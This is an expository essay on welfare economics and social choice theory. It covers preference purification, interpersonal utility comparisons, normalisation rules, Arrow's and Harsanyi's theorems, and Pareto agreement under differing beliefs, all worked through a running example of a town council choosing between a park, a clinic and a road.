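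The results varied a lot between rules. The online figures below come from a follow-up with 500 people:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Transitivity, reversed | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, reversed | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
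| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Independence, reversed, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

People who accepted transitivity mostly treated their violations of it as mistakes. The evidence for independence, which the lottery methods depend on, is much weaker. Among the online participants, 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its reverse, but those who accepted the reverse were just as willing to change their choices to fit it.

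The more reflective participants did not favor independence either. Online participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped independence in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that these correlations are hard to interpret. Tiredness may also explain many of the conflicts people left unresolved. In a version of the laboratory experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last.

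### Cake at the front of the counter

The philosopher Daniel Hausman coined the term "preference purification" for working out what someone would prefer if they reasoned without mistakes. The approach is common in behavioural welfare economics, which tries to measure how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use it to justify nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without restricting them. They say a good nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves, meaning by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

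Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this picture puts a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit at a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. If those facts don't determine which option is better overall, more reasoning won't either. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. His choice can therefore depend on the display, as Joe's does. If so, removing Joe's errors wouldn't reveal a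 fixed preference for the cafeteria to satisfy.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household that overpays for the same electricity has made one, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, without relying on anyone's judgement. For most inconsistencies, there is no such ranking of the options. In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week, and more of them picked something unhealthy when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day they chose seems a poor reason to want a different snack a week later, but that doesn't tell us whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake. Savage's revision has the same weakness. He could have become consistent by changing his first choice instead, but he didn't because he felt surer about the rewritten question.

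Infante and colleagues also ask what error the prospect-theory formula corrects. Someone facing Allais's gambles has just read that the chance of winning nothing is 1%, and would presumably say so if asked. They seem to have misjudged the probabilities only if we compare them with someone who maximises expected utility, and few people reason that way. A doctor with an unconscious patient and a set of inconsistent survey answers may still need the formula to reach a decision. Infante and colleagues don't object if she treats this as "regularisation", fitting untidy data to a model, and doesn't believe she has discovered what the patient really wanted. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker themselves called the existence of true underlying preferences controversial, and defended their assumptions partly as the best available for rough data.

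Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach more directly by distinguishing procedural rationality, or reasoning well, from structural rationality, or having attitudes that fit together. If purification aims at structural rationality, it doesn't need an inner agent who has already done the reasoning. We would look for a coherent set of preferences that fits the rest of what the person thinks and wants. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but several coherent sets may fit equally well, as Savage's two ways of becoming consistent suggest.

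*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles. The first is that what is good for Joe doesn't depend on how the cafeteria arranges its counter. The second, consumer sovereignty, is that Joe's own choices determine what is good for him. When his choices change with the arrangement, we have to give up one of these principles.

### Preferences made while answering

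The psychologist Paul Slovic generalized from the preference reversals he had found with Lichtenstein, arguing that people often construct their preferences as they answer. On this view, the price someone puts on a bet and their choice between two bets need not be distorted reports of a value they already had.

If so, some of what looks like elicitation bias isn't bias, because there was no earlier preference for the procedure to measure incorrectly. An interviewer could still be wrong about something else, such as how a resident will feel once the clinic opens.

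But people don't seem to construct their preferences entirely from nothing. Nearly all the business students still valued the keyboard above the trackball, even though their prices followed their social security numbers, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually corrected their intransitive choices. Ana may be certain that she prefers the park to the road but have no settled view on whether the clinic is worth a 40% or a 50% chance of the park.

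When people's preferences are unsettled, the interviewer can at least help them form preferences carefully. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend showing people their inconsistent answers and working with them to resolve the inconsistencies, and using the formulas when staff lack the time or training for this. An interviewer following this advice would describe the clinic in several ways, point out conflicts in residents' answers and give them time to reconsider. Ana might still end up with different utilities depending on which of two equally careful interviewers she spoke to.

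### Reporting a range

An interviewer can also leave some comparisons open and report an incomplete ranking, or give a range of utilities instead of a single number. For the student with the mug, that range would be $3.12 to $7.12.

A standard objection to acting on incomplete preferences is that it leaves a person open to exploitation. Suppose this student has $7 and someone offers her the mug for it. She doesn't rank the $7 above the mug, so she may accept. Someone then offers her $4 for the mug, and since she doesn't rank the mug above $4, she may accept again. She has lost $3, though she considered neither trade a change for the worse. But a person doesn't need a complete ranking to be hard to exploit. The student can protect herself by remembering what she gave up and refusing to end up with less, although her choices then depend on her history as well as her current options. Infante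 and colleagues point out that someone who never trades is also safe from such exploitation, although no context-independent preference matches that habit.

The council may need only a range of values to make a group decision. Suppose different methods place the clinic within a band 0.32 wide on each resident's scale from worst project to best, the same width as the gap between 0.48 and 0.80 for the state of health. If the bands are centred on the true values, the clinic is worth between 4.8 and 11.2 to Ana and between 2.2 and 3.8 each to Ben and Cara. Its total on the common scale we stipulated is then between 9.2 and 18.8. The park's total is 20 and the road's is 10, so the park ranks first wherever the clinic falls in its range, but the clinic could rank above or below the road.

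The result depends on which methods the interviewer includes, since adding a bad one can make the range too wide to rank the options. Even then, the range can guide a choice. If the land for the park became unavailable, a council that wanted to limit its regret would build the clinic rather than the road. Choosing the clinic could leave the town at most 0.8 units worse off than choosing the road, while choosing the road could leave it as much as 8.8 units worse off than choosing the clinic.

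## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

The park has the highest total only on the scale we stipulated. Dividing Ana's utilities by ten would put the park last without changing any of her choices, so the council can't tell from those choices which scale is right.

Ana's preferences are the exact reverse of Ben's and Cara's, even over lotteries. So the project with the highest total utility depends only on how much Ana gains, relative to what Ben and Cara each lose, if the town builds the park instead of the road. If that ratio is above 2, the park has the highest total. If it is below 2, the road does, and at exactly 2 all three projects tie. On the stipulated scale, Ana gains 20 and the other two lose 5 each, so the ratio is 4. Dividing Ana's utilities by ten makes it 0.4, which gives the road the highest total.

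Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call this a comparison of units, as opposed to levels. They give the example that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which compares levels, and that the gap between those two people is greater than what a child gains from an extra scoop of ice cream, which compares units. Adding up utilities requires only comparable units, because adding a constant to all of Ana's numbers changes every project's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

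### The Brahmin's claim

The economist Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could test comparisons between one person's utility and another's. In a comment from 1938, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he recalled a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's ideas to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with him but couldn't think of a way to prove him wrong. Offering Ana a choice between the park and the road can settle which she prefers, but no choice that she or Ben makes can settle whether she gains more than he loses.

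Later economists often cited Robbins as having shown that comparing different people's utility is meaningless, but Mises Wire points out that he didn't say so. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists admitted that this assumption was ethical and didn't come from economics.

Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, gives a practical example of the problem. A host with one pot asks two guests to rate three drinks from 1 to 10. The first gives coffee 6, tea 4 and hot chocolate 3, and the second gives them 6, 7 and 8. Coffee has the highest total, but the guests may be using the scale differently. The first may give a 1 to a drink he would barely consider, while the second reserves 1 to 3 for drinks he would never drink. Further questions would reduce the ambiguity, but Kirkwood argues that the host must eventually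 use his own judgement. He recommends making such judgements openly and showing how different ones would change the result. The council could do this by publishing the ratio of 2 at which its decision flips.

### Waking up as Ana or as Ben

Harsanyi replied that people compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's place. An extended preference is a preference between being one person, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and being another. Suppose you will wake up as Ana with probability q and otherwise as Ben, and you are asked whether you would rather the town had built the park or the road. If you are indifferent at q = 0.2, you are treating Ana's gain as four times Ben's loss, because 0.2 times her gain must equal 0.8 times his loss. If your preferences over such lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, they give you a single utility function that measures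 both people's lives in the same unit.

It isn't obvious that these preferences make sense, since Ana can't be Ben. Greaves and Lederman defend them with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who knew that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar before he realised it was him. Believing "I am making a mess" is different from believing "John Perry is making a mess", and preferences, like beliefs, can be about one's own position in the world. People can also prefer things they know won't happen, as a sick person may prefer to be well.

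A harder question is whether everyone has the same extended preferences. Harsanyi thought fully informed people would. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Something in their genes or upbringing must have caused the difference. Harsanyi claimed that if we include those causes in the descriptions of the two lives, the disagreement disappears.

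John Broome objected that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil does the opposite. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves high earnings. Learning what causes people to love high earnings gives her no reason to change her mind, and the same goes for Neil.

I find Broome's objection convincing, and it matters for the town.

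Someone indifferent at q = 0.2 favours the park. Someone indifferent at q = 0.4 thinks Ana gains only one and a half times what Ben loses, and so favours the road. The council would have to combine these conflicting judgements, which is much like the problem it started with.

Greaves and Lederman show that unanimous extended preferences can also cause trouble. Suppose two people each prefer outcome W to outcome Z for themselves. Everyone would nevertheless rather be the first person in Z than the second in W, and rather be the second in Z than the first in W. If we respect all these preferences, we go round in a circle:

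- the first person is better off in W than in Z;
- the first person in Z is better off than the second in W;
- the second person is better off in W than in Z;
- the second person in Z is better off than the first in W.

We could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to defer to each person's preferences about that person's own life, so that Olga ranks Neil's possible lives as Neil does. But Greaves and Lederman argue that people can be informed and rational, in the usual sense, without deferring in this way.

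### A dollar from Ana and a dollar from Ben

Councils often compare benefits in money. Suppose Ben and Cara each earn four times as much as Ana, and an extra dollar is worth 0.04 units of utility to her and 0.01 to each of them. Ana likes the road least, and would pay $500 to get the park instead or $200 to get the clinic instead. Ben and Cara like the park least, and would each pay $500 to get the road instead or $300 to get the clinic instead. The totals are $500 for the park, $800 for the clinic and $1,000 for the road.

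The road wins because Ben and Cara can give up $500 more easily than Ana can. It also wins under the test of whether a policy's winners could compensate its losers and still come out ahead, since Ben and Cara could pay Ana $500 for the loss of the park and have $500 worth of benefit left over. Economists adopted this test to avoid interpersonal comparisons, but Greaves and Lederman point out that using it in effect means assuming that an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good.

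The usual correction is to give more weight to poorer people's dollars. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, each of Ana's dollars should count four times as much as Ben's or Cara's. The totals become $2,000, $1,400 and $1,000, and the park wins again. But this assumes that income affects everyone's utility in the same way. If Ana has a disability that makes ordinary life expensive, a dollar may be worth more to her than to someone else with the same income.

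### Equal ranges and equal variances

Normalisation rescales everyone's utilities by a common rule, using only the utilities themselves. The 0–1 rule sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Ana's utilities become 1, 0.4 and 0, and Ben's and Cara's become 0, 0.6 and 1. Ben and Cara now each lose as much from the park as Ana gains, so the road wins.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical. We could set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to give everyone's utilities the same variance, which means dividing them by their standard deviation (8.22 for Ana and 2.05 for Ben and Cara). The totals under each rule, with everyone's worst project at 0, are these:

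| | Park | Clinic | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stipulated scale | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 0–1 rule | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Utilities add up to 1 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| Equal variance | 2.43 | 3.89 | 4.87 |

Equal variance and the 0–1 rule agree here because Ana's utilities have the same pattern as Ben's, upside down, but they can disagree when the patterns differ. Suppose there are ten projects. One resident puts five at the top of her scale and five at the bottom, while another has one favourite, one he hates and eight halfway between. The 0–1 rule gives them the same range, so she has much more influence than he does in most choices between two projects. Compared with the 0–1 rule, equal variance shrinks her utilities relative to his by a factor of about 2.2.

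Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that equal variance gives everyone an equal say. We can treat Ana's utilities as the coordinates of a point, (20, 8, 0). Someone who is indifferent between all three projects is on the line where the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on the result. The further someone is from that line, the more influence they have. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument leads to the 0–1 rule.

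They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure, so they add an argument from voting power. When nothing is known about the other people's utilities, giving a person slightly more weight has some expected benefit for that person, measured by their own normalised utilities. Equal variance is the only normalisation that makes this expected benefit the same whoever gets the extra weight.

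The assumptions behind these rules depend on what the rules are for. If the 0–1 rule is meant to describe how much people benefit, it assumes that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart in utility, which is false in the town by stipulation. A council could instead accept that Ana gains more and still use the rule to limit her influence, so that people with very strong preferences don't dominate every decision. It could also believe that there is no fact about who gains more, and use the rule as a fair way to reach agreement.

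### A rubbish tip that nobody wants

Normalised results can change when someone adds an option that has no chance of winning. Suppose a councillor proposes a rubbish tip near Ben's and Cara's houses. Ana finds it as bad as the road, and Ben and Cara find it much worse than anything else on the list:

| | Park | Clinic | Road | Tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's utility | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
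| Ben's and Cara's utility, each | 0 | 3 | 5 | −10 |
| Ana, 0–1 rule | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben and Cara, 0–1 rule, each | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, 0–1 rule | 2.33 | 2.13 | 2 | 0 |

The park now beats the road. Ben's and Cara's utilities span 15 units, so the 5 units between the park and the road are only a third of their range. Scaling to equal variance also puts the park first. Taking the tip off the list puts the road first again, so whoever writes the list could decide the winner. On the stipulated scale, the totals for the other three projects are the same with or without the tip.

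According to the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation has this kind of dependence if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide everything. Such normalisations also reward people for lying about their utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that normalising separately for each decision can produce cycles, in which the group chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

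They therefore recommend normalising over all the decisions the group might face. This would also let some decisions matter more to one person than to another. If, on the stipulated scale, Ana's and Ben's utilities vary equally across all those decisions, her gain from the park still counts as four times his loss, and the park wins. But the council would need to know the residents' utilities for decisions it may never make. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this drawback because they want a standard of correctness, not a practical procedure.

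### Asking the residents to agree

The council could instead ask the residents to make the comparisons themselves. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, ask two people at a time. In their example, both people give $0 a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1. The first gives $500 a utility of 0.50, the second gives it 0.75, and they agree on 0.55 as a pair. Since 0.55 = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75, the pair's utility function must be 0.8 times the first person's plus 0.2 times the second's.

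That one agreement determines the rest of the pair's utilities. If $200 has a utility of 0.20 for the first person and 0.40 for the second, it must have a utility of 0.24 for the pair. If the pair assigned it 0.32 instead, there would be two gambles, A and B, for which each person preferred A but the pair preferred B.

The comparisons combine like exchange rates. If two of Ana's units are worth one of Ben's, and three of Ben's are worth one of Cara's, then six of Ana's are worth one of Cara's. A group of n people therefore needs only n − 1 agreements, which is two for our three residents but 2,999 for a town of 3,000. For large groups, Baucells and Sarin suggest agreements between coalitions.

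The method assumes that every pair can agree on a rate. But Ana and Ben want opposite things, and the rate affects who gets their way, so it may depend more on who negotiates better than on who benefits more. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, propose making the comparison easier by asking people to rank how strongly they prefer one option to another, without using lotteries. This keeps attitudes to risk out of the numbers, but the residents still have to decide whose preferences are stronger.

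### What a rating of 70 means

Life-satisfaction surveys ask everyone to rate their lives on the same scale, but people may use that scale differently, as Kirkwood's guests might. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measured these differences by asking 3,358 American online workers to rate things that should be the same for everyone. The 18 calibration questions included how dark a circle was and how good the respondent's memory would be in a described situation.

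Some people gave higher numbers in general, and some spread their answers more widely. Benjamin and colleagues represent this with a shift and a stretch for each person:

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (common-scale rating − 60).

A person's common-scale rating is the average rating respondents would report if they were all in that person's state. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 8 points on the 100-point scale, and 95% of the stretches were between 0.4 and 1.6.

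Differences that large could reverse the town's decision. Suppose the council got its table from ratings, and Ana has a stretch of 1.6 while Ben and Cara each have 0.4. Ana's 20-point gain from the park then becomes 12.5 points on the common scale, and Ben's and Cara's 5-point losses also become 12.5 points each. The corrected totals are 12.5 for the park, 20 for the clinic and 25 for the road.

Benjamin and colleagues tested their correction by asking people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. With both measures standardised, a perfect match would give a coefficient of 1. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. It also cut the variance of life satisfaction by more than half, though most of the reduction came from removing random errors in people's answers. The estimated relationships between life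 satisfaction and characteristics such as income and marriage barely changed.

The correction works for groups but not for individuals. Even with 18 questions, the typical standard error of a person's estimated stretch was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.38 across people. The council could use the method to compare a thousand residents like Ana with a thousand like Ben, but the estimates for Ana and Ben alone would be too imprecise to compare.

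Kaiser (2026), commenting on the study, calls the small effect on those relationships good news if it holds more widely, but asks whether the results would be the same in other cultures. He also notes that even if everyone uses the scale the same way, a step from 60 to 70 may not represent the same change in well-being as a step from 70 to 80.

Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling their corrected ratings "true" well-being, because that would require further philosophical assumptions. Their method assumes that how people rate circles and imagined situations is, on average, a guide to how they rate their own lives. If the Brahmin claimed that his top rating stood for ten times as much happiness as an untouchable's, his ratings of the circles couldn't disprove the claim.

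## What rule should combine conflicting utilities?

A council that doubts every comparison of utilities could hold votes instead. Ben and Cara both prefer the road to the clinic and the clinic to the park, so the road beats each of the other projects by two votes to one. Nobody has to say how much anyone gains.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Other residents might be less convenient. Suppose Dan, Eve and Femi rank the projects like this:

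| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan | Park | Clinic | Road |
| Eve | Clinic | Road | Park |
| Femi | Road | Park | Clinic |

Dan and Femi prefer the park to the clinic, Dan and Eve prefer the clinic to the road, and Eve and Femi prefer the road to the park. Each of those pairs is a majority, so the group's preferences form a cycle. If the council puts two projects to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, whoever chooses the order decides the result. The road wins if the first vote is between the park and the clinic, and the park wins if it is between the clinic and the road.

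The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings avoids them without creating worse problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
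- Pareto condition: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options.

We can turn the cycle above into a sketch of a proof. A set of members is decisive if the group agrees with them whenever they all prefer one option to another. By the Pareto condition, the set of all members is decisive. Suppose we split a decisive set of two or more people into two parts, where the first part ranks the projects as Dan does, the second as Eve does, and everyone outside the set as Femi does. Both parts prefer the clinic to the road, so the group does too. If the group also puts the park above the road, it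 sides with the first part against everybody else. If it doesn't, it must put the clinic above the park, and so side with the second part against everybody else. By independence, whichever part the group sides with will decide between those two projects whatever anyone thinks of the third. A similar argument extends this to every pair, so that part is itself decisive. We can therefore keep finding smaller decisive sets until only one person is left, who is a dictator.

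Familiar voting rules each violate one of the conditions. The Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate, violates independence. Suppose two voters rank four candidates B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. B wins 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves B to the bottom, A wins 7 to 6, although no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

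Majority voting works if we can rule out some combinations of rankings. We can put the town's projects in a line, with the park on the left, the clinic in the middle and the road on the right, so that Ana, Ben and Cara each like a project less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters all have preferences of this shape, majorities never cycle and the winner is the middle voter's favourite, which here is the road. No arrangement of the line gives Dan's, Eve's and Femi's rankings all this shape.

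### Why cardinal utilities don't help on their own

Arrow let his rules use only rankings because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds with cardinal utilities, which measure how much more a person prefers one option to another, if those measurements can't be compared between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) sets out this result in a general framework.

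Independence makes the gaps useless because it requires the council to look at only two options at a time, such as the park and the clinic. Ana's utilities for them are 20 and 8, but we can rescale her utility function to make them 1 and 0.99, or any other two numbers in the same order. The size of a gap is meaningful only when compared with another gap, either Ana's own gap between other options, which independence excludes, or somebody else's.

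One way out of Arrow's theorem is to allow comparisons of utility between people. If units are comparable, adding up utilities meets all of Arrow's other conditions. If levels are comparable, so does choosing the option under which the worst-off person is best off. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information about utility the most promising escape from the theorem. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, is less hopeful, arguing that even with comparable units and levels, the available rules must ignore a range of concerns about distribution.

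The other way out is to drop independence, as a council does when it normalises everyone's utilities from 0 to 1. Most social choice theorists now treat this as a separate solution that needs no comparisons between people, but Baccelli argues that dropping independence also allows such comparisons. The 0–1 rule, for example, treats the difference in utility between a person's worst and best options as equal for everyone.

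### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi reached a positive result in 1955 by considering lotteries. He made three assumptions:

1. Each member's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The group's preferences meet them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

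W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

To see why, we can describe each lottery by a list of the members' expected utilities. By the third assumption, two lotteries with the same list are equally good for the group, so W depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two. The group also maximises expected utility, so its value for the coin toss is the average of its values for the two lotteries. The same holds for a biased coin, with the averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property. If the group also respects unanimous strict preferences, the weights can always be chosen so that none is negative.

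All three residents are indifferent between the clinic and a lottery with a 40% chance of the park and a 60% chance of the road, so by the theorem the council must be too. The clinic therefore lies 40% of the way from the road to the park on the council's scale, whatever the weights, and can never be the sole winner.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we divide Ana's utilities by ten and multiply her weight by ten, the weighted sum stays the same, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing the scale on which to compare people's utilities. The theorem therefore can't settle whether the park or the road should win.

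### The sum, the worst-off and the product

Two well-known rules choose the clinic anyway. The worst-off rule ranks options by the utility of whoever does worst under them. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should be, as *Cultural theory and political philosophy* quotes it, "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", though Rawls put equal basic liberties first. The product rule multiplies the utilities together, as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. With each person's worst project at 0, the scores are these:

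| | Park | Clinic | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Worst-off | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 72 | 0 |

The worst-off rule requires utility levels that are comparable across people, and the zeros in the table may not represent equal welfare. If Ben and Cara start 10 units better off than Ana, they each have 10 with the park, 13 with the clinic and 15 with the road. The worst-off person then has 10 with the park, 8 with the clinic and 0 with the road, so the park wins. If Ana instead starts 10 units ahead, the road wins.

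The product rule doesn't need comparable units. Dividing Ana's utilities by ten divides every product by ten, which doesn't change the ranking. The rule compares proportional changes, so doubling Ana's utility exactly offsets halving Ben's. But proportions depend on where zero is. Nash set zero at what each party would get if they failed to agree. If failing to agree would leave each resident 11 units below their worst project, the products become 3,751 for the park, 3,724 for the clinic and 2,816 for the road. The lower we set zero, the more closely the product rule's ranking matches the sum's.

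Harsanyi's theorem implies that a council using the worst-off or product rule must break one of his assumptions. Which one it breaks depends on how it judges lotteries. If it scores each possible result by the worst-off rule and then averages the scores, the 40–60 lottery between the park and the road scores 0, because somebody gets nothing either way, while the clinic scores 3. Adding a row of street trees worth 0.1 to each resident, whether they get the park or the road, raises the lottery's score only to 0.1. The council still builds the clinic, even though all three residents prefer the lottery with trees.

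*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about designing an AI system that acts for everyone, uses this kind of case to argue against adding a term for equality to a group's utility function. The post asks whether equality between people is worth overruling everybody. I think this is hard for supporters of the worst-off rule to answer, since the person the rule is meant to protect also wants the lottery.

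The council could instead apply the worst-off rule to the residents' expected utilities. It would then never overrule everybody. But a 20% chance of the park and an 80% chance of the road gives each resident an expected utility of 4, which beats the clinic's 3, while the park or the road for certain still scores 0. The best lottery under the product rule gives the park a one-third chance and the road a two-thirds chance, with expected utilities of 6.67, 3.33 and 3.33 and a product of about 74. Ana's chance of getting her way then equals her share of the three residents. Under either rule, the council prefers a lottery between the park and the road to either one for certain, which violates the independence condition on lotteries.

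### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a group is sometimes right to prefer a random choice between outcomes to any one of them. Suppose the council has one allotment to give away, worth 5 units to either Ben or Cara. The total is 5 whether the council gives it to Ben, gives it to Cara or tosses a coin. A council that ranks options by their total is indifferent between all three, but most people would think the coin toss fairer.

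A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the outcomes need fuller descriptions. Getting the plot after a fair toss differs from getting it through favouritism, and if the residents care about the difference, their utilities should reflect it. But the theorem requires preferences over every lottery that we can build from the outcomes, including nonsensical ones such as a fair toss whose prize is "Ben gets the plot without a toss". The reply therefore lets us keep the weighted sum, but it weakens the proof that we should use it.

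Another reply is that the council might never hand over the plot. Suppose Ben wins the toss. If the council prefers tossing a coin to giving Ben the plot, it should toss again, and so on each time. To avoid this, it has to remember that it has already held a fair toss and change its preference accordingly. That seems sensible, but it means giving up the idea that only present and future outcomes matter.

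A commenter on the AI post gives an example that doesn't rely on a taste for fairness. Two parties each want nearly all of the same resource, and if they fight, each has a 30% chance of getting it. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance. Awarding the resource to either party would leave the other worse off than fighting. So if the group must make nobody worse off in expectation, it has to prefer the toss to either of its possible outcomes. Someone else suggested tossing the coin first and then maximizing a weighted sum of utilities that counts only the winner's. This works, but the commenter objected that the parties would already have settled the conflict by agreeing to the toss, and that the sum they maximize afterwards wouldn't represent what they jointly wanted.

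### What is the sum a sum of?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The functions in Harsanyi's sum represent people's preferences between lotteries, but a utilitarian wants to add up welfare, which those functions may not measure.

Suppose two people both rank lotteries by the expected square root of their welfare. One policy gives each of them 9 units of welfare, and another gives one person 25 and the other nothing. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 3 + 3 = 6 for the first policy and 5 + 0 = 5 for the second, so the group chooses the first, even though its total welfare is 18 rather than 25. Someone who thinks benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people could accept all three of Harsanyi's assumptions and welcome this result.

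If people like taking risks, adding up their utilities can favor inequality. Suppose two people each rank lotteries by the expected square of their welfare. The sum then prefers giving 6 units to one and none to the other (36) over giving 4 units to each (32), although the first option is less equal and provides less total welfare. The AI post claims that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already account for this. On that view, a society of people who like risk should accept more inequality. But it isn't obvious why liking to gamble with one's own welfare should commit anyone to accepting more inequality between people.

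Harsanyi's supporters can ask what makes it true that one person's welfare is 25 and not 5. If only preferences between lotteries give meaning to the gaps between welfare levels, the separate welfare scale has no basis and the objection fails. This is the earlier dispute about whether Ana's 40% measures how much she wants the clinic. Anyone who thinks we can measure welfare in some other way, such as by how people feel from moment to moment, can answer the question and keep the objection. In either case, the theorem still requires the council to maximise some weighted sum of the utilities that people's choices between lotteries reveal, whether or not it calls that sum welfare.

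### Agreeing for opposite reasons

So far the residents have agreed about how likely each result is. When people disagree about this, even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide to what the group should choose. In 2004 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each of them, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from the duel and prefers to fight. Under the Pareto condition, the group should prefer it too. But one of them will win and the other will lose, so the total is certain to be −4, and they agree to fight only because at least one of them badly overestimates his chance of winning.

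The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, recounts Mongin's proof that when people's beliefs differ, the Pareto condition forces a group that maximises expected utility to adopt one member's preferences.

Suppose, for example, that Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that a new road would bring lorries through the town, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. If the council adds their expected utilities with equal weights, Ana's tastes get a weight of 0.9 and Ben's get 0.1 if the lorries come, and the reverse if they don't. The council then acts as though its tastes depended on the lorries, whereas someone who maximises expected utility has the same utility function whatever happens. Unless Ana and Ben have the same beliefs or the same tastes, the council can have a single utility function only by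 giving one of them no weight.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoided this result by restricting the Pareto condition to options for which the differences in belief don't matter. The restricted condition doesn't apply to the duel, but it implies that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and, more surprisingly, that the group's belief is a weighted average of theirs.

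Brandl's rule scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them up, and it averages everyone's beliefs with equal weight. Averaging the duellists' beliefs gives each a 50% chance of winning, so the duel is worth −2 to each of them and the group rejects it.

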